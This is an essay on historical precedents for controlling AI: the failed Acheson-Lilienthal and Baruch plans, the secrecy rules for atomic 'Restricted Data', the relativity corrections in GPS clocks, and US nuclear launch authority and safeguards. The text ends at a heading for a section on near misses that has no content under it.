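Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the report especially helpful to the Soviets, who printed 30,000 copies in translation. Ord thinks it mostly confirmed what spies had already told them. Both accounts mention one exception, a sentence in the first edition about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The Americans cut the sentence from the second edition, and the Soviets found it by comparing the two.

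### Bohr's approaches and the Franck Report

Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and to start negotiating international control. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, he warned of an arms race and called for a full exchange of information, but he did not explain how control would work.

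Churchill rejected the idea outright and thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe write that Bohr only thought he had, and that the president mostly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. The second account fits better with what happened in September 1944, when Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that officials should look into Bohr's activities in case he leaked information to the Russians. Bohr's plan would have revealed less than they feared, because Stalin already knew about the project from his spies.

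In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck warned that the United States could not keep the basic science secret, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and damage the chances of an agreement. The Franck Report, as it became known, suggested demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A scientific panel that included Fermi and Oppenheimer considered several kinds of demonstration and reluctantly concluded that none would make Japan surrender.

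### How the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme would have worked

Within months of Hiroshima, international control became a respectable policy. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN commission to study it. The US State Department then asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal for a plan, and the committee's consultants, led by Oppenheimer, finished one in March 1946.

The consultants started from the view that inspection alone would not be enough. If governments could lawfully run plants that made bomb material, inspectors would have to prove that some of the material was going into bombs. The consultants proposed to change who owned the plants:

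1. The UN would create an Atomic Development Authority, which would take over all uranium and thorium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs.
2. Governments would close their own dangerous plants. They could keep research laboratories and power reactors under the Authority's licence and inspection.
3. The Authority would supply those reactors with fuel that it had "denatured", meaning mixed with another isotope so that it would not explode.
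4. It would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no country would hold most of them if the arrangement collapsed.
5. It would do its own research, including research on weapons.

Under these rules, any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would be a breach, whatever its stated purpose, so an inspector would only have to find it. Other governments would then have time to react, because a country with only a mine or a half-built plant would still need a long time to build a bomb. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history, enforcement relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

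The scheme had technical gaps. Denaturing partly works for uranium, because a bomb-maker has to enrich the diluted fuel again, but a bomb-maker can use even the mixed plutonium that power reactors produce. The consultants admitted that a determined country could undo denaturing. They did not explain what would happen to the existing American bombs, probably on purpose, since some supporters wanted to destroy them and others wanted to give them to the UN.

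### The Baruch Plan and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch opened on 14 June 1946 by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He kept the Authority but made three large changes. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. Private industry would keep mining and refining, and the Authority would only license or inspect that work. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

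The change to the mining rules weakened the warning system. If companies could lawfully mine uranium, finding a mine would no longer prove a violation, and inspectors would again have to find out where the ore was going.

The veto mattered little in practice, though it got most of the attention, because the only serious penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and the other powers could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made this point publicly at the time.

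The order of the steps mattered more. The Soviets would first reveal their uranium deposits and the state of their research, while the United States could still make bombs and would give them up only at the end. If Washington abandoned the plan halfway, it would keep its weapons and also know which Soviet sites to target. Wallace complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to show both first.

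Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite sequence. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the Soviet Union would not accept comparable inspection.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the mines | The Authority | Private industry, under licence or inspection | No international owner |
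| Who owns plants that can make bomb material | The Authority | The Authority owns or manages them | No international owner |
| When the US gives up its bombs | At the end, details unclear | At the end | Within three months |
| Who punishes violators | No automatic punishment | The UN, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |

In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood that the plan could not go ahead without the Soviets. Backovsky and Bryson write in *Going Nuclear?* that the Soviets vetoed it, but their abstention was not formally a veto.

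### Why the negotiations failed

The simplest explanation for the failure of the talks is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused any terms. Historians think he committed fully to building one after August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons either. This is strong testimony, although Gromyko had helped make the talks fail. Historians have also written much less about the Soviet side of the negotiations than about the American side.

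The American terms gave Stalin good reasons to refuse. In its first detailed attack on the plan, the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch's team preferred no deal to a more generous one. By mid-1946 Moscow was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that Washington was too.

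Secrecy helps explain why the Americans saw so little need to compromise. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, had said in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years, which was nearly right. But Groves controlled the information, so few people could argue with him. Military planners once drew up a war plan calling for 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spies turned the American public against sharing anything.

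Truman appointed Baruch to negotiate largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's. The scientists who might have defended the original plan spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American atomic programme.

These explanations are compatible, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the talks fail. Secrecy and domestic politics explain the poor American offer, but a better one would probably have failed too. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb, and a different negotiator could not have solved that problem. But nobody offered Stalin a fairer plan once the commission was at work, so the claim that he would have refused one is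 untested.

### What AI researchers take from the case

Ord warns that secrecy will not protect an AI project's lead. He estimates that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within two months to two years. He concedes that only the Soviets spied this well, and that sympathy for communism gave them unusually willing recruits. But theft could matter more for AI than it did for the bomb, because stolen model weights are already the finished product. The Soviets had detailed bomb designs in 1945 and still needed four years, because they had to find uranium and build reactors.

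Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy damages decisions inside a government, as Groves's forecasts did, as well as trust between governments. They want scientists to learn some politics and then help draft policy. They also note that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. A country that can survive an attack and still destroy its enemy gains little from more warheads.

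Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea and argue that new technologies may need control on a similar scale. In an AI version, an international body might own every data centre large enough to train the most capable models. The mere existence of any other data centre of that size would then be a breach. This arrangement would be simpler to police than a rule about how people may use their chips. But the atomic industry of 1946 was small and government-owned, while companies worldwide already depend on AI data centres. Baruch gave up international ownership of mines even though far less money was at stake.

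Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a personal essay, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly. Later history gives this some support, since the UN dissolved its commission in 1952, while the much weaker IAEA, founded in 1957, still exists.

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and warn that rivals will not see an AI plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which in their view became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. Stalin might have refused a fair plan too, which weakens the case as evidence for this warning. The warning is still sensible, because an unfair plan gives a reluctant government an easy excuse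 to refuse. But it is hard to follow, because the leading country has the most to offer and the least reason to offer it, and would have nothing left to bargain with if it gave up its advantage first.

### Whether a crisis opens a window for radical plans

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that proposals that normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. If so, people who want strict control of AI should prepare plans now and wait for a shock. Zaidi and Dafoe have only one case, so they recommend studying the decisions within it rather than the outcome.

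Some of those decisions fit the theory. Bohr's proposal failed in 1944, but by the end of 1945 public pressure had pushed Truman to support international control before he had obtained anything in return. Others fit it less well. Secretary of State James Byrnes came to favour cooperation after he noticed that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets, so he was moved more by tactics than by alarm. In one October 1945 poll, 67 per cent of Americans wanted the powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent supported control through the UN Security Council.

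The timing of the radical plans doesn't show what prompted them either, because several possible causes coincided. Hiroshima frightened people, but it also ended the secrecy that had prevented almost everyone from proposing anything. The war had also just finished, and governments were already building new international institutions.

A crisis can also make violent plans more acceptable. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening it with war. Public support for a preventive war grew noticeably after 1950, once the Soviets had tested their bomb. A shock from AI might therefore lead to a treaty, or it might equally lead one country to attack another's data centres.

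The case supports a more modest claim, that governments sometimes consider plans they would have dismissed a year earlier. This openness lasted less than a year after Hiroshima. Oppenheimer's group had only about two months to write its plan, which helps explain why it relied on an unproven idea like denaturing.

### The talks of 2026

At a summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026)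 points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

These understandings are closer to the December 1945 agreement to set up a commission than to the Baruch Plan. Neither country has promised to give up chips or open its data centres, so they have not yet had to argue about who goes first, which was a major reason the 1946 negotiations failed.

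The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its aims. People would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check developers' risk management, and bad actors would not get hold of the technology. The independent checks come closest to the inspections proposed in the 1940s, but they apply to companies, and the announcement does not explain how one government would check another. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. The Baruch Plan won ten of twelve votes, but not that of the Soviet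 Union, the only country then racing to match the United States.

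## Relativity, secret physics and GPS

The US government regulated nuclear weapons and much of the information needed to build them, but it never regulated Einstein's theory of relativity, which the designers of the atomic bomb hardly needed. In the Global Positioning System (GPS), it controlled radio signals and receivers. One version of the argument from past technologies nevertheless claims that relativity was dangerous knowledge in the 1940s and 1950s, that governments regulated it, and that people stayed in control of it well enough that phones now rely on it to find their position through GPS.

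### E = mc² and the bomb

Einstein's theory of special relativity, published in 1905, describes how measurements of time, distance and energy depend on speed. One result, E = mc², means that anything that gives off energy loses mass equal to that energy divided by the square of the speed of light. Splitting a uranium-235 nucleus with a neutron releases about 200 million electronvolts, and the products are about 0.09 per cent lighter than the original nucleus and neutron combined. The Hiroshima bomb released energy equivalent to about 15,000 tons of TNT, which corresponds to a loss of 0.7 grams.

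E = mc² holds for every release of energy, including ordinary explosions. A ton of TNT loses about 0.05 milligrams of mass when it explodes, but chemists didn't need relativity to invent explosives.

The energy of fission comes mainly from electric repulsion. A uranium nucleus contains 92 protons, which repel one another, and a stronger force that acts only at very short range holds them together. Once the nucleus has split, the two fragments are too far apart for that force to hold them, and the repulsion drives them away from each other. A law of electricity from 1785 gives the energy:

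energy ≈ 1.44 × protons in one fragment × protons in the other ÷ distance between their centres

The energy is in millions of electronvolts and the distance in femtometres (millionths of a billionth of a metre). If the fragments have 56 and 36 protons and their centres are 17 femtometres apart when they separate, the energy is about 171 million electronvolts, close to what physicists measure. The remaining energy comes out in neutrons, radiation and the later decay of the fragments.

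Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch made a similar estimate on a walk in Sweden at Christmas 1938, soon after chemists in Berlin had found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Meitner then compared the masses of the nuclei and found that the fragments together should be lighter than the original nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass. By E = mc², that difference is equivalent to about 200 million electronvolts, which matched their first estimate, made without relativity.

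Robert Serber, the physicist who briefed new arrivals at Los Alamos in April 1943, addressed the popular belief about Einstein's equation in his notes to the published lectures, *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992). He wrote that physicists can discuss fission without relativity, because its effects are too small to matter much. The fragments and neutrons move at only a few per cent of the speed of light, so relativity changes their calculated energies by less than one per cent. The designers needed to know how readily neutrons split uranium, how many new neutrons came out and how fast they could push the metal together. They learned this mostly by experiment.

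Einstein contributed little to the US atomic bomb project beyond signing the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb. He had not heard of fission until Leo Szilard brought him the letter, according to a physicist's review of Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* in *Inference* (2021). In 1940 the US Army refused him clearance to work on the project.

### Restricted Data

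Congress did regulate nuclear knowledge. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, while the UN was still debating the Baruch Plan. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power. In 1954, Congress rewrote the law to let private companies build reactors and added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data.

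Most US government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone produces it until the government releases it, so lawyers call it "born secret". On the government's reading, this covers even a bomb design that a private citizen works out at home from library books. Passing it on is a crime if the person intends to harm the United States or help another country, or has reason to believe that either will happen.

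The definition goes by subject and doesn't name any theory. But the subjects cut across physics, so the AEC sometimes restricted work that had little direct connection with weapons. The review in Inference gives several examples:

- In 1950 Hans Bethe, who was scrupulous about secrets, wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American*. The AEC decided that an article on the subject by someone like Bethe was itself a revelation, and had several thousand copies destroyed along with the printing plates.
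- The AEC kept research on controlled fusion, which aims to generate power from the reaction used in hydrogen bombs, secret until 1958.
- In 1969 Keith Brueckner, a physicist working with a private company, applied for patents on using lasers to produce fusion. Officials told him that his work was classified, because weapons scientists had already had the same ideas. He filed a dozen more applications, and the two sides eventually compromised.

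The law faced its strongest test in 1979, when the government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had worked out the bomb's basic design from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. In that design, X-rays from a fission bomb compress the fusion fuel before it ignites. The government's lawyers argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and that combining public facts can produce a secret.

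Judge Robert Warren granted the order in March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". During the case, a researcher for the magazine's side found reports on weapon design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had reconstructed much of the same design. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

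No higher court ever decided whether Congress can make secret what private citizens discover for themselves. That question would matter if the government tried to apply the same kind of law to AI, since frontier developers are private companies and produce most of the relevant knowledge without any government role. Publication of the hydrogen bomb secret doesn't seem to have led to any new hydrogen bombs. A country can't use the design without a working fission bomb, which requires a supply of fissile material.

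### Andreessen's account of classified physics

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, has given the best-known recent account of officials using this history as a precedent. He gave it in December 2024 on a podcast from The Free Press, a media company in which he and his wife had been small early investors, as it disclosed in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. That May he had met Biden administration officials and objected that nobody can restrict mathematics that is already public. By his account, they answered that the government had classified "entire branches of physics" during the Cold War, that these had disappeared from public view and stopped advancing, and that it could do the same to the mathematics underneath AI. He called the meetings "absolutely horrifying", and they played a key role in his decision to endorse Donald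 Trump, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024).

His business partner, Ben Horowitz, remembers a narrower claim. In the interview *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026), he recalled telling a White House official that regulating AI models meant outlawing mathematics. The official replied: "Yes, we can do that. We did that in the '40s around nuclear physics." The official added that some of the material was still classified, though Horowitz said he did not know what it was. A retelling on The Portal Wiki, a fan site, uses "theoretical physics" instead of "nuclear physics", which turns a fairly accurate remark about the 1946 Act into a claim that the government hid fundamental science.

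Andreessen did not name the officials, and none of them is known to have described the conversation. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen's story, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group. But Sacks joined the government only under Trump, so his agreement is weak evidence of what Biden's officials said. Sam Altman disputed a related claim, that the administration wanted to allow only a few large AI companies. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing", he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman ran one of the companies that such a policy would have protected, and he did not address the remark about physics.

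The administration's public positions don't suggest a plan to classify AI. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, the Commerce Department declined to recommend restrictions on open-weight models. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI, unlike atomic weapons, was developing outside government and its security clearances. An official may still have said roughly what Horowitz remembers, which would have been alarming for an investor to hear but was nearly accurate as history.

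Andreessen's stronger version, in which branches of physics became secret and stopped, does not fit the record well. Controlled fusion is the best candidate for such a branch. The AEC kept it secret for several years, but American, British and Soviet physicists all kept working on it in secret. When they presented their results in Geneva in 1958, the Americans learned more from the Soviets than the reverse, according to Inference. The secrecy mainly kept the groups from learning from one another. Meanwhile, the AEC paid for large particle accelerators, and physicists published the results in ordinary journals.

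The threat would also be hard to carry out in the form Andreessen describes. In 1946 the US government employed, or had recently employed, nearly everyone in the country who knew how to build a bomb. The mathematics behind AI is mostly linear algebra, calculus and probability, which universities everywhere teach to undergraduates. Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects, so Congress would probably also need to pass a new law. A government could more plausibly classify a few frontier developers' detailed methods, such as those for preparing data and keeping very large training runs stable. The companies already keep much of that secret for commercial reasons.

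### Relativity research during the Cold War

Horowitz also wondered whether the government had "put something away" that would have solved the problems physicists are stuck on today. The size of the US secrecy system makes this sound more plausible than it is. The government regularly produces about three times as many classified records as unclassified ones, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books. If officials had hidden a branch of fundamental physics, gravity would be a natural place to look, because military officers and aircraft companies in the 1950s hoped it would have spectacular uses.

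General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, describes gravity as a bending of space and time. By the early 1950s, few physicists worked on it. Peter Bergmann, a former assistant of Einstein's, said that to follow the field you only had to know what your six best friends were doing. The nearest thing to a ban came from within physics, when Samuel Goudsmit proposed that the *Physical Review*, the leading American journal, stop accepting papers on general relativity and unified field theory. *The Chapel Hill Conference in Context* (Rickles, 2011) recounts that the physicist John Wheeler had to intervene. Federal agencies mostly paid for physics that promised quicker results for defence.

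Some of the money that revived the field came from people who hoped for anti-gravity machines. Roger Babson, a financier, sponsored an essay prize for ideas about blocking or absorbing gravity. Bryce DeWitt, a young physicist, won it in 1953 with an essay he wrote in one evening, which called the project a waste of time. According to Rickles (2021), in *Behind the scenes of the 1957 Chapel Hill Conference*, the next year's winners were two physicists who had entered a hoax. Their suggestion that gravity could be converted into nuclear energy still attracted military and industrial interest. Agnew Bahnson, who made industrial air conditioners and dreamed of flying saucers, then paid for an institute at the University of North Carolina in Chapel Hill and hired DeWitt to work there. Wheeler insisted that all of the institute's publicity disclaim any connection with anti-gravity research.

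Only a few years after physicists had built the hydrogen bomb, military agencies suspected that research on gravity might be useful, and they paid for it to be done openly. The US Air Force ran its own programme on gravity from 1956 to 1972, and the 1957 Chapel Hill conference was the first outside meeting it supported, according to Joshua Goldberg's *US Air Force Support of General Relativity*. Goldberg, who managed part of the funding, arranged a $5,000 grant and seats on military transport planes for physicists from abroad. Eleven nations took part, and the organisers published a report of the talks and discussions. Rickles credits the conference with settling whether gravitational waves are real and with prompting the search for them, which succeeded in 2015.

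A secret programme could have existed alongside an open conference, but secret programmes leave traces. Names missing from the journals alerted Soviet scientists to the Manhattan Project, for example. Relativists, by contrast, kept publishing, and their number grew every year. American secrecy also would not have stopped Soviet, British or Polish physicists from making the same discovery.

Wheeler's career shows which physics the government kept secret. From 1951 to 1953 he ran Matterhorn B, a secret hydrogen bomb project at Princeton. In 1952 he also began teaching the university's first course on relativity, and he later popularised the term "black hole". He published his work on gravity but kept his weapons work in an office safe.

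In January 1953 Wheeler lost a six-page extract from a secret history of the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington, as Wellerstein (2019) recounts in *John Wheeler’s H-bomb blues*. The history's compilers in Congress wanted to use it against Robert Oppenheimer and others who had opposed the bomb, and Wheeler had agreed to check the draft. In the morning he wedged an envelope behind some pipes in the train's toilet and forgot it for a few minutes, and the extract went missing. The FBI never found it. Wheeler later listed the secrets it revealed, including that compressing the fuel was useful and that radiation could compress it. Morland worked out the same idea 26 years later without using lost documents.

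### How GPS uses relativity

In early 1958 two physicists, Christian Møller and Bertel Laurent, visited the Chapel Hill institute to study how gravity affects artificial satellites and atomic clocks. GPS later made the subject practical. Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver works out its distance from the satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light, which is about 30 centimetres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second).

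Relativity affects the satellite clocks in two opposite ways. Moving clocks run slow, by a fraction that is nearly

speed² ÷ (2 × speed of light²)

GPS satellites travel at about 3.87 kilometres a second, so their clocks lose about 7.2 microseconds (millionths of a second) a day. Clocks also run faster where gravity is weaker. Compared with a clock on the ground, a satellite clock gains a fraction of about

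4.43 millimetres × (1 ÷ Earth's radius − 1 ÷ orbit's radius)

The Earth's mass enters Einstein's equations as a length, 4.43 millimetres. The Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres and a GPS satellite's orbital radius is 26,560 kilometres, so weaker gravity makes the satellite's clock gain about 45.7 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground. Subtracting the slowing caused by the satellite's speed leaves a net gain of about 38.5 microseconds a day, in which time light travels about 11.5 kilometres.

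Popular accounts often conclude that without relativity a GPS position would drift by 11 kilometres a day. This is wrong, because the clock in a phone is not accurate enough to measure the signal's travel time directly. The receiver treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown, along with its three coordinates, and solves for all four using at least four satellites. For each satellite it has an equation of this form:

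measured range = true distance + speed of light × (receiver clock error − satellite clock error)

If every satellite clock is fast by the same amount, every measured range changes equally. The receiver treats this change as an error in its own clock and still calculates nearly the right position. A small error remains because it calculates each satellite's position for slightly the wrong moment. After one day, the clocks would be off by 38.5 microseconds, in which time a satellite moves about 15 centimetres. The receiver's reported time would be wrong by the full 38.5 microseconds, which would matter for the telephone networks and power grids that use GPS as a clock.

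Engineers avoid the problem by setting the clocks slow before launch. The satellites' basic frequency should be 10.23 megahertz as seen from the ground, so the manufacturers set it to 10.22999999543 megahertz.

The US Navy's test satellite NTS-2, launched on 23 June 1977, carried the first caesium atomic clock in orbit. According to Neil Ashby, a physicist who wrote the standard account of relativity in GPS, people on the project disagreed about the size and even the direction of the relativistic effect, and some doubted that it was real. The engineers therefore built in a device that could correct the clock's frequency on command and left it switched off for about 20 days. Theory, including the effects of the Earth's shape and spin, predicted that the clock would run fast by 446.5 parts in a trillion, or 38.6 microseconds a day. The clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion. The difference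 was less than one per cent and within the accuracy of the clock, and the engineers switched the correction on.

### What governments controlled in GPS

The US military built GPS to guide its own forces and weapons, and it kept the most accurate signal for them by encrypting it. In 1983, after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS for free. The Defense Department worried that enemies would use the civilian signal too, so from 1990 it usually made that signal less accurate on purpose, a policy called Selective Availability. It did this mainly by varying the timing of each satellite's signal by small amounts that only military receivers could correct for.

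These errors were hundreds of times smaller than the error that builds up in one day without a correction for relativity, but they distorted positions far more because they differed from satellite to satellite.

| Clock error | Same for every satellite? | Effect on position |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity uncorrected for one day, 38.5 microseconds | Yes | About 15 centimetres |
| Selective Availability, roughly 0.1 microseconds | No | Up to about 100 metres |

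Civilians soon found a way around Selective Availability. A receiver at a known location can compare its calculated position with its true one and broadcast corrections to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a network of stations that did this, so one part of the government was spending money to undo another's policy. During the Gulf War, the military switched Selective Availability off because it had too few military receivers and many troops were using civilian ones. President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight.

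The government also restricted exports of receivers that could guide a missile. For many years the US rules covered receivers that worked above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) at speeds of 1,000 knots or more. Missile-exporting countries later agreed on a threshold of 600 metres a second. Many manufacturers build in a cut-off, which can also make receivers on hobbyists' high-altitude balloons lose their position. The cut-off stops someone from simply putting a phone's receiver in a rocket, but a skilled programmer can write receiver software without it.

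All of these controls depended on things that the government owned or that companies sold. The military could quickly degrade the GPS signal because it ran the satellites. A frontier developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can similarly limit what users do with the model or cut them off. Users of an open-weight model have their own copies, so the developer can't do either.

### Who could understand relativity, and who could check it

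People sometimes cite relativity as proof that society can safely use science that almost nobody understands. Few people were experts in it. In 1919 a colleague suggested to the British astronomer Arthur Eddington that he must be one of only three people who understood general relativity, and Eddington is supposed to have said that he was trying to think who the third might be.

But anyone with the right training could check the theory, and physicists did repeatedly. In 1919 Eddington and other British astronomers measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight and compared the result with the figure Einstein had already published. In 1971 Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating took four atomic clocks around the world on ordinary airliners, once in each direction, with plane tickets making up most of the cost. Theory predicted that the clocks would lose about 40 nanoseconds flying east and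 gain about 275 flying west. They lost 59 flying east and gained 273 flying west, which agreed with the predictions to within the estimated errors.

Trained people could also catch the experts' mistakes. In 1936 Einstein and Nathan Rosen submitted a paper to the *Physical Review* arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. An anonymous referee found an error in it, and Einstein, though offended, later changed the conclusion. Physicists argued over whether such waves carry energy until the Chapel Hill conference, where Richard Feynman suggested imagining beads that slide along a rough stick. A passing wave would move the beads, and their rubbing would heat the stick, so the wave must carry energy. In a letter that Rickles quotes, Wheeler had hoped that the institute would make relativity so clear that "every competent worker knows what is right and what is wrong".

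Outsiders can't yet test advanced AI in the same way. No accepted theory gives them a prediction to test, and an AI system can produce a proof too long for anyone to read. The NTS-2 engineers could leave their correction switched off for 20 days because they knew what number to look for and because a wrong answer would only have left them with a badly set clock.

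## Who controls the launch of nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no accident has ever set off a nuclear explosion. People who say that humans stayed in control of nuclear weapons usually have these facts in mind. The Cold War record is much worse if control also means that only authorised people could have fired the weapons, and that those people would have known what was really happening when they decided.

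The US government wants a nuclear weapon always to detonate when the president authorises it and never otherwise, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. These aims conflict, because a lock that keeps out a thief can also delay a legitimate order. A 1959 study at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, concluded that absolute safety was impossible while weapons had to be ready for use, and that designers had to "play the percentages". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes the study.

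### How a president orders a launch

In the United States only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Generals can advise, but the president doesn't need their agreement or that of Congress, and neither can overrule the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support this authority. If they detected an attack, a launch would go roughly like this:

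1. The president joins an emergency call with the Secretary of Defense and military leaders, who describe the attack and the options.
2. The president chooses a prepared war plan from the "football", a case that a military aide always keeps nearby, or asks for a new plan if there is time.
3. The president proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit".
4. The Pentagon and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, pass the order on to the crews.

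A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to fire before the missiles landed would have less than 10 minutes to review the information and decide. Critics want to remove the option of launching so quickly, because the president would then have to wait for better information. Defenders of the option reply, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the president is already free to wait, and that having both choices strengthens deterrence.

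The launch codes verify who is giving the order, but not whether it is a good one. Officers have a duty to follow only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to a refusal.

### Two-person rule and coded locks

The two-person rule requires at least two cleared and trained people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule stops a disturbed or disloyal person from acting alone, but it does not stop two people who agree to act together.

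A permissive action link is a coded lock in the weapon itself. According to the U.S. Air Force, it prevents anyone from arming or firing the weapon without an authorised code. The original concern was weapons stationed abroad. Around 1960, American inspectors in Germany and Turkey found local pilots sitting in planes loaded with usable US nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a rifle. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2022) show that Sandia recommended both a two-person rule and coded controls in October 1961. Later versions of the lock disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass it.

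Such locks are useful only if the people guarding the weapon don't already have the code. Bruce Blair (2015), a former Minuteman crew member, wrote that the missiles' unlock code was eight zeros until 1977 and that the crews all knew it. The Air Force told Congress that such a code had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. The documents Blair quotes mostly support him. A 1973 manual gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. According to its own history, Strategic Air Command wanted to let one officer nap during a shift, which meant relaxing the two-person rule. To do that, it had to take the code out of the launch centres in 1977 so that crews could no longer launch independently. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along.

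Separate devices guard against accidents. A *stronglink* is a switch that blocks electricity from the firing system until it receives a specific pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. A *weaklink* is a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails early in a fire or crash. The US standard is that an accident should have at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion.

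| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The president's codes | Someone else issuing a valid order | A bad decision by the president |
| Two-person rule | One person acting alone | Two people acting together |
| Permissive action link | Use by anyone who holds the weapon but not the code | Use by people who have the code |
| Stronglinks and weaklinks | A nuclear explosion in a crash or fire | Deliberate use |

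None of these safeguards would help if the president gave a valid order because of a false alarm.

### Four near misses

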